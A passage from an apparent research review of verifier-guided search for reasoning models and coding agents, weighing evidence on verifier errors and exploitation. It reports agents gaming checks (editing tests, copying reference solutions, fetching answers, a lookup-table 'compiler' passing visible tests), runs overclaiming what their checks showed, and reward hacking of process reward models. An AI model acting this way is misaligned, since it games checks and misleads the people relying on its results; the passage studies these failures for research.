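One of Joo and Klabjan's experiments suggests that random errors do limited damage. They added fresh noise to every score during beam search on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 13% of its original value, and tripling the noise raised the loss only to 17%. If the effects of noise multiplied over the steps, tripling it should have done far more harm. The loss probably levels off because a search that chooses almost at random performs much like the unaided generator.

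### Discarded solutions

Most of the direct evidence concerns good paths that the verifier discarded. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator finish each candidate four times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted the candidate as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They attributed the failure to the generator if it had proposed no valid candidate at some step, and to the verifier if it had discarded every valid candidate available.

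Yu and colleagues found that the verifier caused 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the problems. They measured this only for the value model and assumed that the generator would fail about as often under the step checker.

These percentages probably overstate how many problems a better verifier would have solved. A candidate counts as valid if at least one of 16 attempts reaches the right answer, so a candidate with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 56% chance of counting as valid. Discarding such a candidate is often reasonable. Some attempts may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

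Still, the value model selected candidates poorly. Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to choose candidates almost at random. This kept a valid candidate more often than following the model's ranking did, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the levels left out of training. If eight of 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one valid candidate 68% of the time. A verifier that gives similar candidates similar scores can do worse than random selection because it can fill all eight places with versions of one wrong idea.

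Generating more candidates didn't prevent verifier errors. Yu and colleagues examined the first step separately, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier got only slightly better at keeping one, stopped improving or got worse. It failed most often when few of the candidates were valid.

Verifiers also pass over correct answers when they judge complete solutions. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, at least one of eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, but the verifier picked a correct one about 7 percentage points less often. The verifier can make this mistake at every step in beam search, but only once in best-of-n, when it picks the final solution.

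### Exploited scores

Fewer of the experiments show search exploiting the verifier's mistakes. The best example is from Snell and colleagues, who found that more search against the same verifier gave worse answers on easy problems. They suggest that the verifier judges most easy solutions correctly, so further search mainly amplifies its mistaken preferences.

Some of the reported outputs support this. Beam search sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps, and sometimes padded a solution with empty steps. In a problem about converting invented units, the solution reached the correct answer of 40 with a score of 0.92. It then continued with lines such as "And we're done!", which scored about 0.9 each. The padding did no harm there, but the verifier gave high scores to steps that contributed nothing.

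Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which judges each step by writing a few more steps and scoring the result. It generally did worst for a given compute budget, and they take this as further evidence that search exploits the verifier. However, looking three steps ahead makes each solution count four times against the budget, so the extra computation could explain the result just as well.

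The match between generator and verifier also seems to matter. Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on a public set of human step labels for GPT-4's solutions. When they used it on PaLM 2's solutions, even plain best-of-n easily exploited it, probably because these solutions looked different from GPT-4's. They then trained the verifier on PaLM 2's own attempts.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers in otherwise identical searches. Three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. The search kept k paths and drew k continuations of each. One version scored paths by how predictable the text was to the generator that wrote it, and the other used a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

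| Generator | Predictability, no search | Predictability, k = 4 | Process reward model, no search | Process reward model, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The process reward model improved all three generators, even though the questions went well beyond mathematics. The two declines under predictability scoring are at most about 1.5 standard errors, so they might be due to chance.

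Dalal and colleagues blame noise in the scores, through the optimizer's curse described earlier. They estimate that search should stop helping beyond

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates, where Δ is the true advantage of the one correct candidate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates.

But this formula compares the correct candidate with the highest-scoring wrong one, whereas a user cares whether selection beats no selection. With 16 candidates and Δ = σ, selection picks the correct one about 26% of the time, compared with 6% without selection. Under Dalal and colleagues' assumptions, independent noise makes search less useful but never harmful. If the declines are real, a more likely cause is that predictability consistently favours some wrong answers, such as common misconceptions.

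The researchers also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and incorrectly with it. The wrong answer consistently scored higher than the correct one, in one case by 0.009. Across 2,770 choices in this subject, 44% had a margin below 0.1, so tiny differences often decided which path the search kept. But a search that maximises a score will usually find a higher-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is right. Checking the questions that search corrected would show whether the higher scores are a sign that search exploited the verifier.

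### Exploitation during training

The clearest example of a generator exploiting a process verifier comes from training, which changes the generator's weights. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a generator trained to maximise the score of a process reward model. The score rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. One high-scoring response was long and neatly divided into steps but contained a basic error and gave the wrong answer.

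*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports similar trouble. DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried process reward models and abandoned them for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The company also concluded that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining it to prevent this takes additional resources.

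DeepSeek also tried to improve its model with Monte Carlo tree search, by training the generator and a value model on the solutions the search found. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore, but it could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model good enough to keep improving the generator.

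This account is weak evidence against search with fixed weights. DeepSeek says that process reward models are good at ranking finished responses and can assist guided search, and that tree search with a trained value model can improve results at run time. Training can teach a generator to produce, on every problem, whatever the verifier overrates, but search with fixed weights can choose only from what the generator already proposes.

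### What carries over to agents

Agents probably face the same difficulty with early choices. At turn 4 of a long task, a verifier has even less information than it does ten steps before the end of a proof, and good candidates may be rare on hard tasks. Step-level selection for agents usually keeps only one path, so a discarded approach returns only if the generator proposes it again. The gains with b = 1 show that this design can still improve on an unaided generator. Anyone with enough compute for several complete runs should compare it with run-level selection, which did at least as well in most of the mathematics experiments.

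The size of the losses is much less likely to carry over to agents. Yu and colleagues found the largest losses in coverage at 32 solutions, and an agent usually submits one. An agent can also use error messages to return to an option that the verifier discarded, although it can't undo some of its actions.

Exploitation could be worse for agents than these experiments suggest. A process reward model for mathematics scores only the written solution, so a generator can exploit its errors only through what it writes. An agent can also tamper with the evidence the verifier uses, for example by editing the tests.

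## Does choosing the best action at every turn make agents cheat more?

An agent in a terminal can cheat by editing a test, copying a reference solution or downloading a published answer. A verifier that rates actions by how much progress they seem to make might rate these shortcuts highly at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues tested this most directly in November 2026. They measured how much step-level selection raised success rates, then checked whether cheating explained the gains.

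### Eighty-nine terminal tasks

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as configuring a web server or repairing a compiler. Two open models, Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) and K2-Horizon (375 billion), generated the actions. Two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as verifiers. Each pairing of generator and verifier attempted every task four times with four candidates per turn and four times with eight. Choosing between two candidates gave much the same results as no selection. The table shows averages over the two verifiers.

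| Generator | Candidates | Turns | Passed | Submitted wrong work | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 70 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 41 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 2.5% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 35 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 65 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 40 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 34 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 10.3% |

The other failures are runs that crashed, filled the model's context or hit the eight-hour time limit.

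With selection, the generator Qwen3.6 submitted wrong work less often. The other generator, K2-Horizon, submitted wrong work about as often as before, but it rarely crashed or ran out of context, so it finished more of its runs.

Doubling the number of candidates from four to eight didn't always help. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight, though the difference could easily be chance. Qwen3.6 improved only with Kimi-K3 as the verifier, where its passes rose from 189 to 207 out of 356 runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the verifier, its passes went from 187 to 186.

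With eight candidates, the agents took about half as many turns as they did without selection, but the generator and verifier together wrote 5.6 to 8.7 times as much text. Bhandari and colleagues did not test whether run-level selection would have gained as much with the same amount of generated text.

### What the verifiers favoured

The researchers sorted the commands in every candidate into types, using simple rules about which program each command ran. Compared with random picks from the same candidates, the verifiers' picks included more actions that edited a file, tested the latest edit, ran some other check or installed a package. They included fewer actions that only read or inspected files, and fewer malformed commands that the harness couldn't run.

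Some of this follows from the verifiers' prompt, which instructed them to prefer concrete, verifiable actions and to penalise repeated failures and premature submission. The preference for longer commands fits the same pattern and helps explain why the runs took so many fewer turns.

Selection does not seem to have encouraged Qwen3.6 to look busy without doing better work, although these preferences could have had that effect. A language-model judge reviewed runs on 36 hard tasks. Without selection, it found that 69% of Qwen3.6's runs claimed more than their checks had shown, and 58% relied on tests that would pass even if the code were wrong. With eight candidates, these shares were 19 and 17 percentage points lower. K2-Horizon started much lower, at 28% and 18%, and selection did not change its shares significantly.

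### Seventeen cases in 2,300 passing runs

For the cheating audit, Bhandari and colleagues used another version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to judge all 2,300 runs that passed. It worked as an agent in its own sandbox and could search the full record of the run, the task's tests and the reference solution. The judge counted a run as cheating if the agent had edited the tests, tampered with the file that records the grade, copied the reference solution or fetched the answer from outside. Installing packages and reading documentation didn't count.

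The judge flagged 17 runs:

| | Passing runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Four candidates | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Eight candidates | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

With selection, the combined cheating rate was 13 in 1,870, or 0.7%. Cheating did not increase from four candidates to eight. Seven cases occurred with Kimi-K3 as the verifier and six with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

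Most of the flagged runs exploited something in the environment or the tests. In three, the agent was supposed to fix a security flaw but instead restored an already fixed file from the project's version history. In three others, it was supposed to repair a program that crashed on shutdown, and it made the program exit before reaching the code that crashed. Only four runs fetched an answer from outside. In two of these, both without selection, the agent downloaded the official source code of the compiler it was meant to repair and copied a one-line fix. Another was the mteb-retrieve run, the only case in which Bhandari and colleagues trace how the verifier selected the shortcut.

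The audit shows that cheating doesn't explain the higher pass rates. For Qwen3.6 with eight candidates, selection raised the pass rate by 7.7 percentage points, and the judge flagged one run out of 712.

### How large an increase could the audit have missed?

With so few cases, it is much harder to tell whether selection changes the rate of cheating. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the cheating rate with selection to the rate without it is 0.23 to 3.2, so selection could have cut cheating to about a quarter or roughly tripled it. For eight candidates compared with four, the interval is 0.1 to 1.6. The real uncertainty is greater, because at least 11 of the 17 cases came from four tasks.

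Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group without selection. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.9% would require about 2,500 passing runs in each group, compared with the 430 available here. The absolute rate of cheating with selection is better established, and the top of its 95% interval is only about 1.2% of passing runs.

Bhandari and colleagues left the 1,260 failed runs out of the audit because failed runs earn no reward. That makes sense for explaining pass rates, but a verifier might also lead agents into shortcuts that don't work, and the audit would miss these.

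The judge model is also closely related to one of the verifier models, so it could have overlooked the same cheating that the verifier let through. It is mildly reassuring that the counts were similar for the two verifiers and that the judge, unlike the verifiers, had access to the tests and reference solution. Neither helps if all three models fail to recognise some kind of cheating.

The audit also covered only cheating on the task's final tests, not exploitation of the verifier that chose the actions. In the merging task, Kimi-K3 approved work with the wrong labels as complete and verified, but the audit did not cover that run because it failed its tests.

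The submissions give a rough indication of how often this happened. With selection, an agent normally submits its work only when the verifier picks a candidate action that submits it. If search were exploiting the verifier heavily, a larger share of submissions should fail with selection than without it. For Qwen3.6, the share that passed rose from 51% without selection to 61% with eight candidates. For K2-Horizon, it was 78% without selection and 79% with it. However, these figures show only the net effect, and selection could have both improved the work and made bad work more convincing. Both verifiers returned a choice without a score, so nobody can check whether their approval rose faster than the quality of the work.

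Results from Kwok and colleagues give some reason for concern, because a steadily rising score turned out to be weak evidence that a run was going well. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 500 runs on terminal tasks step by step, and measured the correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the steps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose at every step. The average was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so scores rose almost as steadily in failed runs. However, this measure ignores the size of each rise, and the scores in failed runs may have stayed lower throughout.

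### Weaker verifiers

Both of Bhandari and colleagues' verifiers were stronger than the models they supervised. At about the same time, Kang and colleagues also tested weak verifiers. Their generator was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It attempted 98 tasks three times each and solved 50.00% without selection. Kang and colleagues prompted their judges in the three ways described earlier (listwise, pointwise and pairwise).

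| Verifier | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None: run the first candidate with a valid format | – | 49.66% |
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 49.32% | 51.02% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.72% | 52.38% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.42% | 54.76% |
| Distilled TMAX-9B, pairwise | 55.44% | 57.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 64.63% | 68.03% |

The distilled verifier is a copy of TMAX-9B that Kang and colleagues trained to imitate about 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. Every row uses the same generator.

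GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that TMAX-9B often proposed good actions without recognising them. When TMAX-9B chose from a list, selection made almost no difference, and the two listwise results differ from the result without selection by two and three runs out of 294. The confidence intervals are wide for the better methods too. Compared with no selection, pairwise judging with eight candidates gained 4.8 points (95% interval −0.7 to 10.2), and the distilled verifier gained 7.1 points (1.4 to 12.9).

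The listwise verifier did about as well as no verifier, as expected from the earlier identity when good and bad choices balance. If a weak verifier's mistakes multiplied over a run, selection should have pushed success well below 50%. Pairwise self-verification also matched or beat the unaided agent in seven other combinations of generator, harness and benchmark. For example, on FeatureBench-Mini, where agents add features to existing software, TMAX-9B's success rate rose from 1.5% to 5.8%, though this covers only 23 tasks.

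Kang and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between many choices and one. They used untrained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to verify their own work. Step-level selection chose among eight actions at each turn, with around 20 turns in a typical run, while run-level selection chose once among three finished runs. The success rates were:

| Model size | No selection | Step-level | Run-level |
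|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.8% | 41.5% | 34.7% |
| 9 billion | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| 27 billion | 71.1% | 73.1% | 73.5% |

The designs use different amounts of computation, and most of the differences in their results could be due to chance. But consulting a weak verifier about 20 times did no more damage than consulting it once. The two designs also worked well together, reaching 66.3% success with the distilled 9-billion-parameter verifier at each step and a choice among three runs at the end.

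These experiments provide little evidence about cheating, because Kang and colleagues did not audit the passing runs. A weak verifier could still replace some honest successes with dishonest ones without changing the success rate.

One of their case studies shows how a verifier can push an agent towards satisfying a check instead of the task. The task's written rule was that each group of equivalent names should be represented by the alphabetically first one, but its worked example contradicted the rule. The agent's program followed the rule, so it failed tests the agent had copied from the example. At step 4, some candidate actions were to investigate the conflict, and another was to rewrite the program with a guessed rule that fitted the example. The verifier, TMAX-27B, chose the rewrite because the alternatives only produced information, though it noted that the guess might be wrong. The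 final tests followed the written rule, and the run failed one of the twelve tests.

Like Bhandari and colleagues' prompt, the prompt here favoured action. It told the verifier to prefer candidates that moved the state towards completion over those that only produced observations. Because such an instruction applies at every turn, it can create the kind of small, consistent bias that best-of-n amplifies. It probably helps on most tasks by stopping agents from inspecting files indefinitely, but it does harm when the agent needs to gather information before acting.

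### Do verifiers get worse later in a run?

To see what distillation had taught the verifier, Kang and colleagues compared its choices with those of its teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,355 saved points from runs on 21 tasks outside the training set. Both models compared the same pairs of candidate actions, and they counted as agreeing when the same candidate won the most comparisons. Agreement rose from 38.5% before distillation to 57.8% afterwards. After distillation, it was 68.13% in turns 1 to 4 and 54.07% in turns 17 to 32.

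This might suggest that a verifier becomes less accurate as a run goes on, which would make compounding worse, but agreement with the teacher is only a proxy for accuracy because nobody knows which of the saved actions would have led to success. The teacher may itself be wrong more often later in a run, when histories are long and the task is partly done. The two models can also disagree without either being wrong if several candidates are equally good.

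The later group of turns also contains a larger share of hard runs, because easy runs often finish before turn 17. The actions came from saved runs, and a verifier's own choices might have led to different situations.

The success rates confirm that agreement is only loosely related to results. Distillation raised agreement by 19 percentage points but the pairwise success rate by only 2.4 points, or seven of 294 runs.

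The disagreements show more about which kinds of mistake remain. Kang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, pick out those in which the distilled verifier was clearly wrong. In 67% of the 1,810 cases it found, the verifier had misjudged what a command would do or whether it would run. In one, the verifier preferred a script meant to free a network port before starting a server. The script killed every process whose command line contained the port number. Its own command line contained that number, so it could have killed itself before starting the server.

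If GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were mostly right, better judgement about commands would improve results considerably. Using more computation with the distilled verifier did not reliably improve them. When it gave five responses for each comparison instead of one, the success rate fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. The drop may be due to chance, but averaging the five responses should have helped if random noise had caused most of the mistakes.

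### A trained critic for software agents

Zainullina and colleagues tested the same loop in 2025 with a critic, a verifier trained to predict whether a run would succeed after a given action. The agent had to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, and the researchers repeated most experiments ten times on 50 bugs. Their fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 16.2% of the bugs without selection and 26.8% when the critic chose among four candidate actions at each step. Both figures have a standard error of about one percentage point.

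Success kept rising with more candidates until it levelled off at eight. Zainullina and colleagues think their critic had reached the limit of what it could distinguish. Smaller critics helped less, but even those with 7 and 8 billion parameters raised success to about 20% and 21%. The critic also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.0% to 27.2%, although the critic wasn't trained on any GPT-4o runs.

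These experiments are the most direct evidence that step-level selection exploits its verifier. The researchers tracked the critic's average score over the course of successful and failed runs, and found that selection raised the scores of failed runs, which they call "value hacking". The optimizer's curse makes some of this inflation unavoidable. Failed runs may also have come closer to success with selection, which would partly justify their higher scores. The critic was still very useful despite the inflation, because it gave successful runs higher scores on average and the agent fixed far more bugs with selection.

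The critic's training target also changed how the agent worked, without any attempt by the agent to cheat. Zainullina and colleagues tried targets that discounted later success, so that the critic favoured quicker solutions. Stronger discounting led to shorter runs and lower success rates. When the researchers read the runs, they found that agents guided by these critics more often skipped important steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

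Overconfidence is a particular problem for tree search, which compares branches with different histories. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had the same model answer questions using tools and judge its own progress after each step. Because models tend to overrate their own work, it scored how much the latest step had added instead of how good the whole attempt looked. On four sets of questions that require several facts, this method did better than independent attempts, even when those had four times the budget. The comparison shows that a model can usefully guide its own search, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring steps this way.

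### Why didn't the pressure produce more cheating?

Choosing among eight candidates at each of 34 turns can in theory move an agent up to about 41 nats from its unaided behaviour. The judge flagged 4 of the 712 runs without selection for cheating, so making every run cheat would require a shift of only log(712/4), or 5.2 nats. Selection could in theory have shifted the agents' behaviour by much more than that, but the judge found almost no cheating.

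The actual change may have been much smaller than the limit, and much of it may not have affected the results. A change of as little as 0.012 nats could raise Qwen3.6's pass rate from 47.5% to 55.2%.

Which actions the verifier favors matters more. Bhandari and colleagues asked their verifiers to choose genuine progress towards completing the task, and the verifiers never saw the results of the final tests. An action that would trick those tests therefore had no advantage unless it also looked like good work, and an honest candidate would often have looked at least as good. Rejecting one necessary step can also be enough to stop an exploit, as with the earlier three-step example.

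In the audit, the judge flagged four cases of cheating among the 1,424 runs with eight candidates per turn, far fewer than the 33 or so predicted by a rough worst-case calculation. The calculation assumes that a single action is enough to cheat, that such an action is equally likely on every turn, and that the verifiers always rank it first. Without selection, the agents took about 67 turns per run. With eight candidates per turn, they drew about 278 actions per run, which gave them roughly four times as many chances to cheat. Scaling up from the four cases found without selection gives the prediction of 33. If the verifiers' rankings were unrelated to cheating, only the 35 or so actions that the agent carried out per run would count, and the prediction would fall to about four, in line with what the judge found.

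With four candidates per turn, the same calculation predicts 19 cases if the verifiers always favor cheating and five if they don't favor it or disfavor it. The judge flagged nine. The predictions rest on only four cases without selection, and some cheating takes several steps, so the comparison can't show that the verifiers were neutral, but it does make a strong and general bias toward cheating unlikely.

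Ordinary mistakes may also have done limited damage because the environment exposed many of them. Most of the clear errors in Kang and colleagues' analysis were about what a command would do, and running a command often shows what it does.

Neither explanation applies when a shortcut looks like progress and produces no error, as in the mteb-retrieve run. The low rate of cheating therefore depends partly on how often tasks offer such shortcuts, and Bhandari and colleagues' 89 tasks may have offered few.

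## Does longer search against visible tests widen the gap between score and real result?

The step-level audit found little cheating, but its verifiers had no access to the tests that decided whether a run passed. An outer search loop selects finished programs by their results on visible tests, so it keeps anything that raises the score, whether or not the program works.

### Two test suites for one program

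Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure the gap between the visible score and the real result. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite averaging 59 tests. A held-out suite averaging 93 tests then checks the program.

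The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

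Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The researchers ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) inside the three outer loops introduced earlier: AIDE and Autoresearch, which favour the best-scoring version so far, and Linear, which always continues from the latest one. Under AIDE, an agent sees only the versions that led to the one it is working on, so it can't learn from the other branches.

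### Larger tasks, different loops, more steps

Most combinations of agent and loop ended with nearly all visible tests passing, but held-out results were much worse, especially on large tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap between the two, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

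Larger tasks also have fewer visible tests per line of code. The small, medium and large tasks average 53, 66 and 54 visible tests, which is about one test per 96 lines of the reference program in the small tasks and one per 840 in the large ones. That leaves more room for untested faults in the larger tasks, however long the search runs.

The choice of loop had no consistent effect. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three loops (Linear, AIDE and Autoresearch). Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. With Claude Code, Linear's gap was not clearly smaller than the others, even though Linear submits its last version whatever the score. This suggests that keeping the top-scoring version is not the main problem. One likely reason is that the agent itself runs the visible tests and edits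 its code until they pass, so even Linear optimizes the code against them.

More search steps did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the average gap over the middle half of runs started fairly small and rose in later steps, while the 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often grew. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the runs by loop instead, the average gap over the middle half rose late in the search for AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter for Autoresearch.

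In one AIDE run, the loop clearly replaced better work with worse. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It then produced the lookup-table "compiler" mentioned earlier, which AIDE selected even though it passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers classified. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find the columns its code for joining tables had produced.

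### Does a gap mean exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an unfinished program can produce a gap without any hacking. Suppose a fraction p of a program's features work, each visible test needs one feature, and each held-out test needs three independent ones. The pass rates are then p and p³. The gap is 19 points when 20% of the features work, peaks at 38 points when 58% work, and falls to 17 points at 90% and zero at 100%. An agent that adds working features one by one would therefore show a widening gap until about 58% of the features worked, even though its held-out results improved steadily.

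This could explain some growth early in a search. It can't explain gaps of 40 points when nearly all the visible tests pass. Gaps that large occur only when features work alone but fail in combination. The agent may have written code to satisfy each test and ignored the rest of the specification, or may have been unable to design a large program well. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones at almost the same visible score, so ability affects the gap.

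Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so on that task the agent could make features work together once the visible tests checked for it. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Missing feedback seems to explain some of the gaps, and the difficulty of the work explains others.

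A gap can appear without any search against the visible tests. The researchers tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, which its own test suite had never checked. A gap of about 14 points can evidently arise without exploiting SpecBench, but the median gap for AIDE's agents on this task was 55 points, so most of theirs needs another explanation.

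The comparison by task size is also weak evidence about the effect of longer search, because it varies the task rather than the number of steps. An earlier study by the same group, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured that effect more directly. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the real test was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

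This is the strongest evidence that the gap widens with search, but it doesn't show that later improvements were less genuine than earlier ones. If a quarter of visible speed-ups always carried over to training, the gap would be three quarters of the share of tasks with a visible speed-up. As that share rose from 35% to 77%, the gap would grow from 26.4 to 57.8 points, even if later improvements were just as genuine. Some genuine speed-ups also fail when tested in training. Speeding up a kernel that accounts for 2% of training time can't shorten training by more than 2%, and measurement noise can easily hide an effect of that size.

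### More attempts at the same flawed test

The simplest outer loop has no memory and draws new programs until one passes the visible tests. As explained earlier, on any one task, extra draws don't make a passing program more likely to be right, which limits how reliable this loop can be.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They used the problems' original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether the programs that passed were correct. Weaker models produced more false passes. Some of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

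Over a mixed set of tasks, more attempts actually increase the share of false passes. Easy tasks drop out early, usually with a correct program, and the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B that make a convenient example. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator gets them right 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. Correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass 25% of the time. The results are then:

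| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program that passed | Nothing passed | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 24% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 28% |

The third attempt adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the loop should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the loop should stop after one. In the HumanEval experiments, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

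So as the search gets longer, the visible pass rate rises towards 100% and a growing share of the passes are false. This happens even though the generator and the test stay the same and no model has learned to exploit the test.

Most outer loops do have memory, so the agent can use test results to revise its program. This removes the fixed ceiling, because feedback can make the agent right more often. But feedback can also make its wrong programs more likely to pass. In the earlier example, with an accuracy of 30% and a false-pass rate of 10%, 81% of the passing programs were correct. If feedback doubled the accuracy to 60% but raised the false-pass rate to 50%, only 75% would be correct, so a pass would be weaker evidence of a correct program even though the agent had improved.

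### Research agents and lucky scores

Agents also use outer loops to develop machine-learning models. The agent trains a model, scores it on validation data, picks a version to improve and submits the best one at the end. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared several such loops on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The best design won a medal in 47.7% of attempts on the benchmark's lighter version, up from a previous best of 39.6%.

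Many of these runs had produced a better model than the one they submitted. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that choosing by the hidden test score instead of the validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Only part of that gain reflects overfitting, because when several models are about equally good, which one gets the highest test score is partly chance, and no validation score could have predicted that.

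Hambardzumyan and colleagues then examined why longer searches had stopped helping. They ran agents on 30 competitions for up to 72 hours and compared the results with the human competitors' rankings. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, an outside program scored every model on the same hidden data, and a separate hidden set decided which model to submit. The average percentile, where 100 is first place, was:

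| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Longer search stopped improving results only when the agents scored their own models. With fixed hidden data, test results kept improving whether models were chosen by that data or by data the search had never used, and the difference between the two stayed marginal. If the agents had been overfitting to the hidden data, choosing by it should have become steadily worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the trouble in earlier work. An agent that draws new validation data for each model sometimes draws an easy sample, and the search then builds on a model that scored well by luck.

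The experiment is good evidence against memorisation of the validation data, at least for searches of this length. It doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the two versions also differed in who computed the scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list agents gaming their own metrics as one source of the problem, and they saw evaluation bugs that gave perfect validation scores and stopped further progress.

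Luck alone widens the gap slowly as search gets longer. With normally distributed noise, the luckiest of 10 equally good models scores about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the luckiest of 100 about 2.5, and the luckiest of 1,000 about 3.2.

Memorisation is also limited because an agent that can't see the validation labels learns about them only through its scores. Suppose it tries 100 models, learns each time only whether the new one beats the best so far, and gets a "yes" at most ten times. There are about 2 × 10¹³ possible sequences of answers, so an agent with a fixed way of responding to them can end up with at most that many different models. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a model's error rate on a random sample can stray from its true one. With 10,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the validation error understates the true error by at most 4.1 percentage points for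 all of those models. The limit for a single model chosen in advance is 1.2 points, so a hundred rounds of selection raise it by only 2.9 points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research when it could in principle be large.

These limits apply only if the validation data are a random sample of what the model will face in use. Kaggle data roughly meet that condition. SpecBench's visible tests don't, because they leave out most combinations of features, so a search can find a solution that passes every visible test but fails on everything they omit.

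### When the scoring program has a hole

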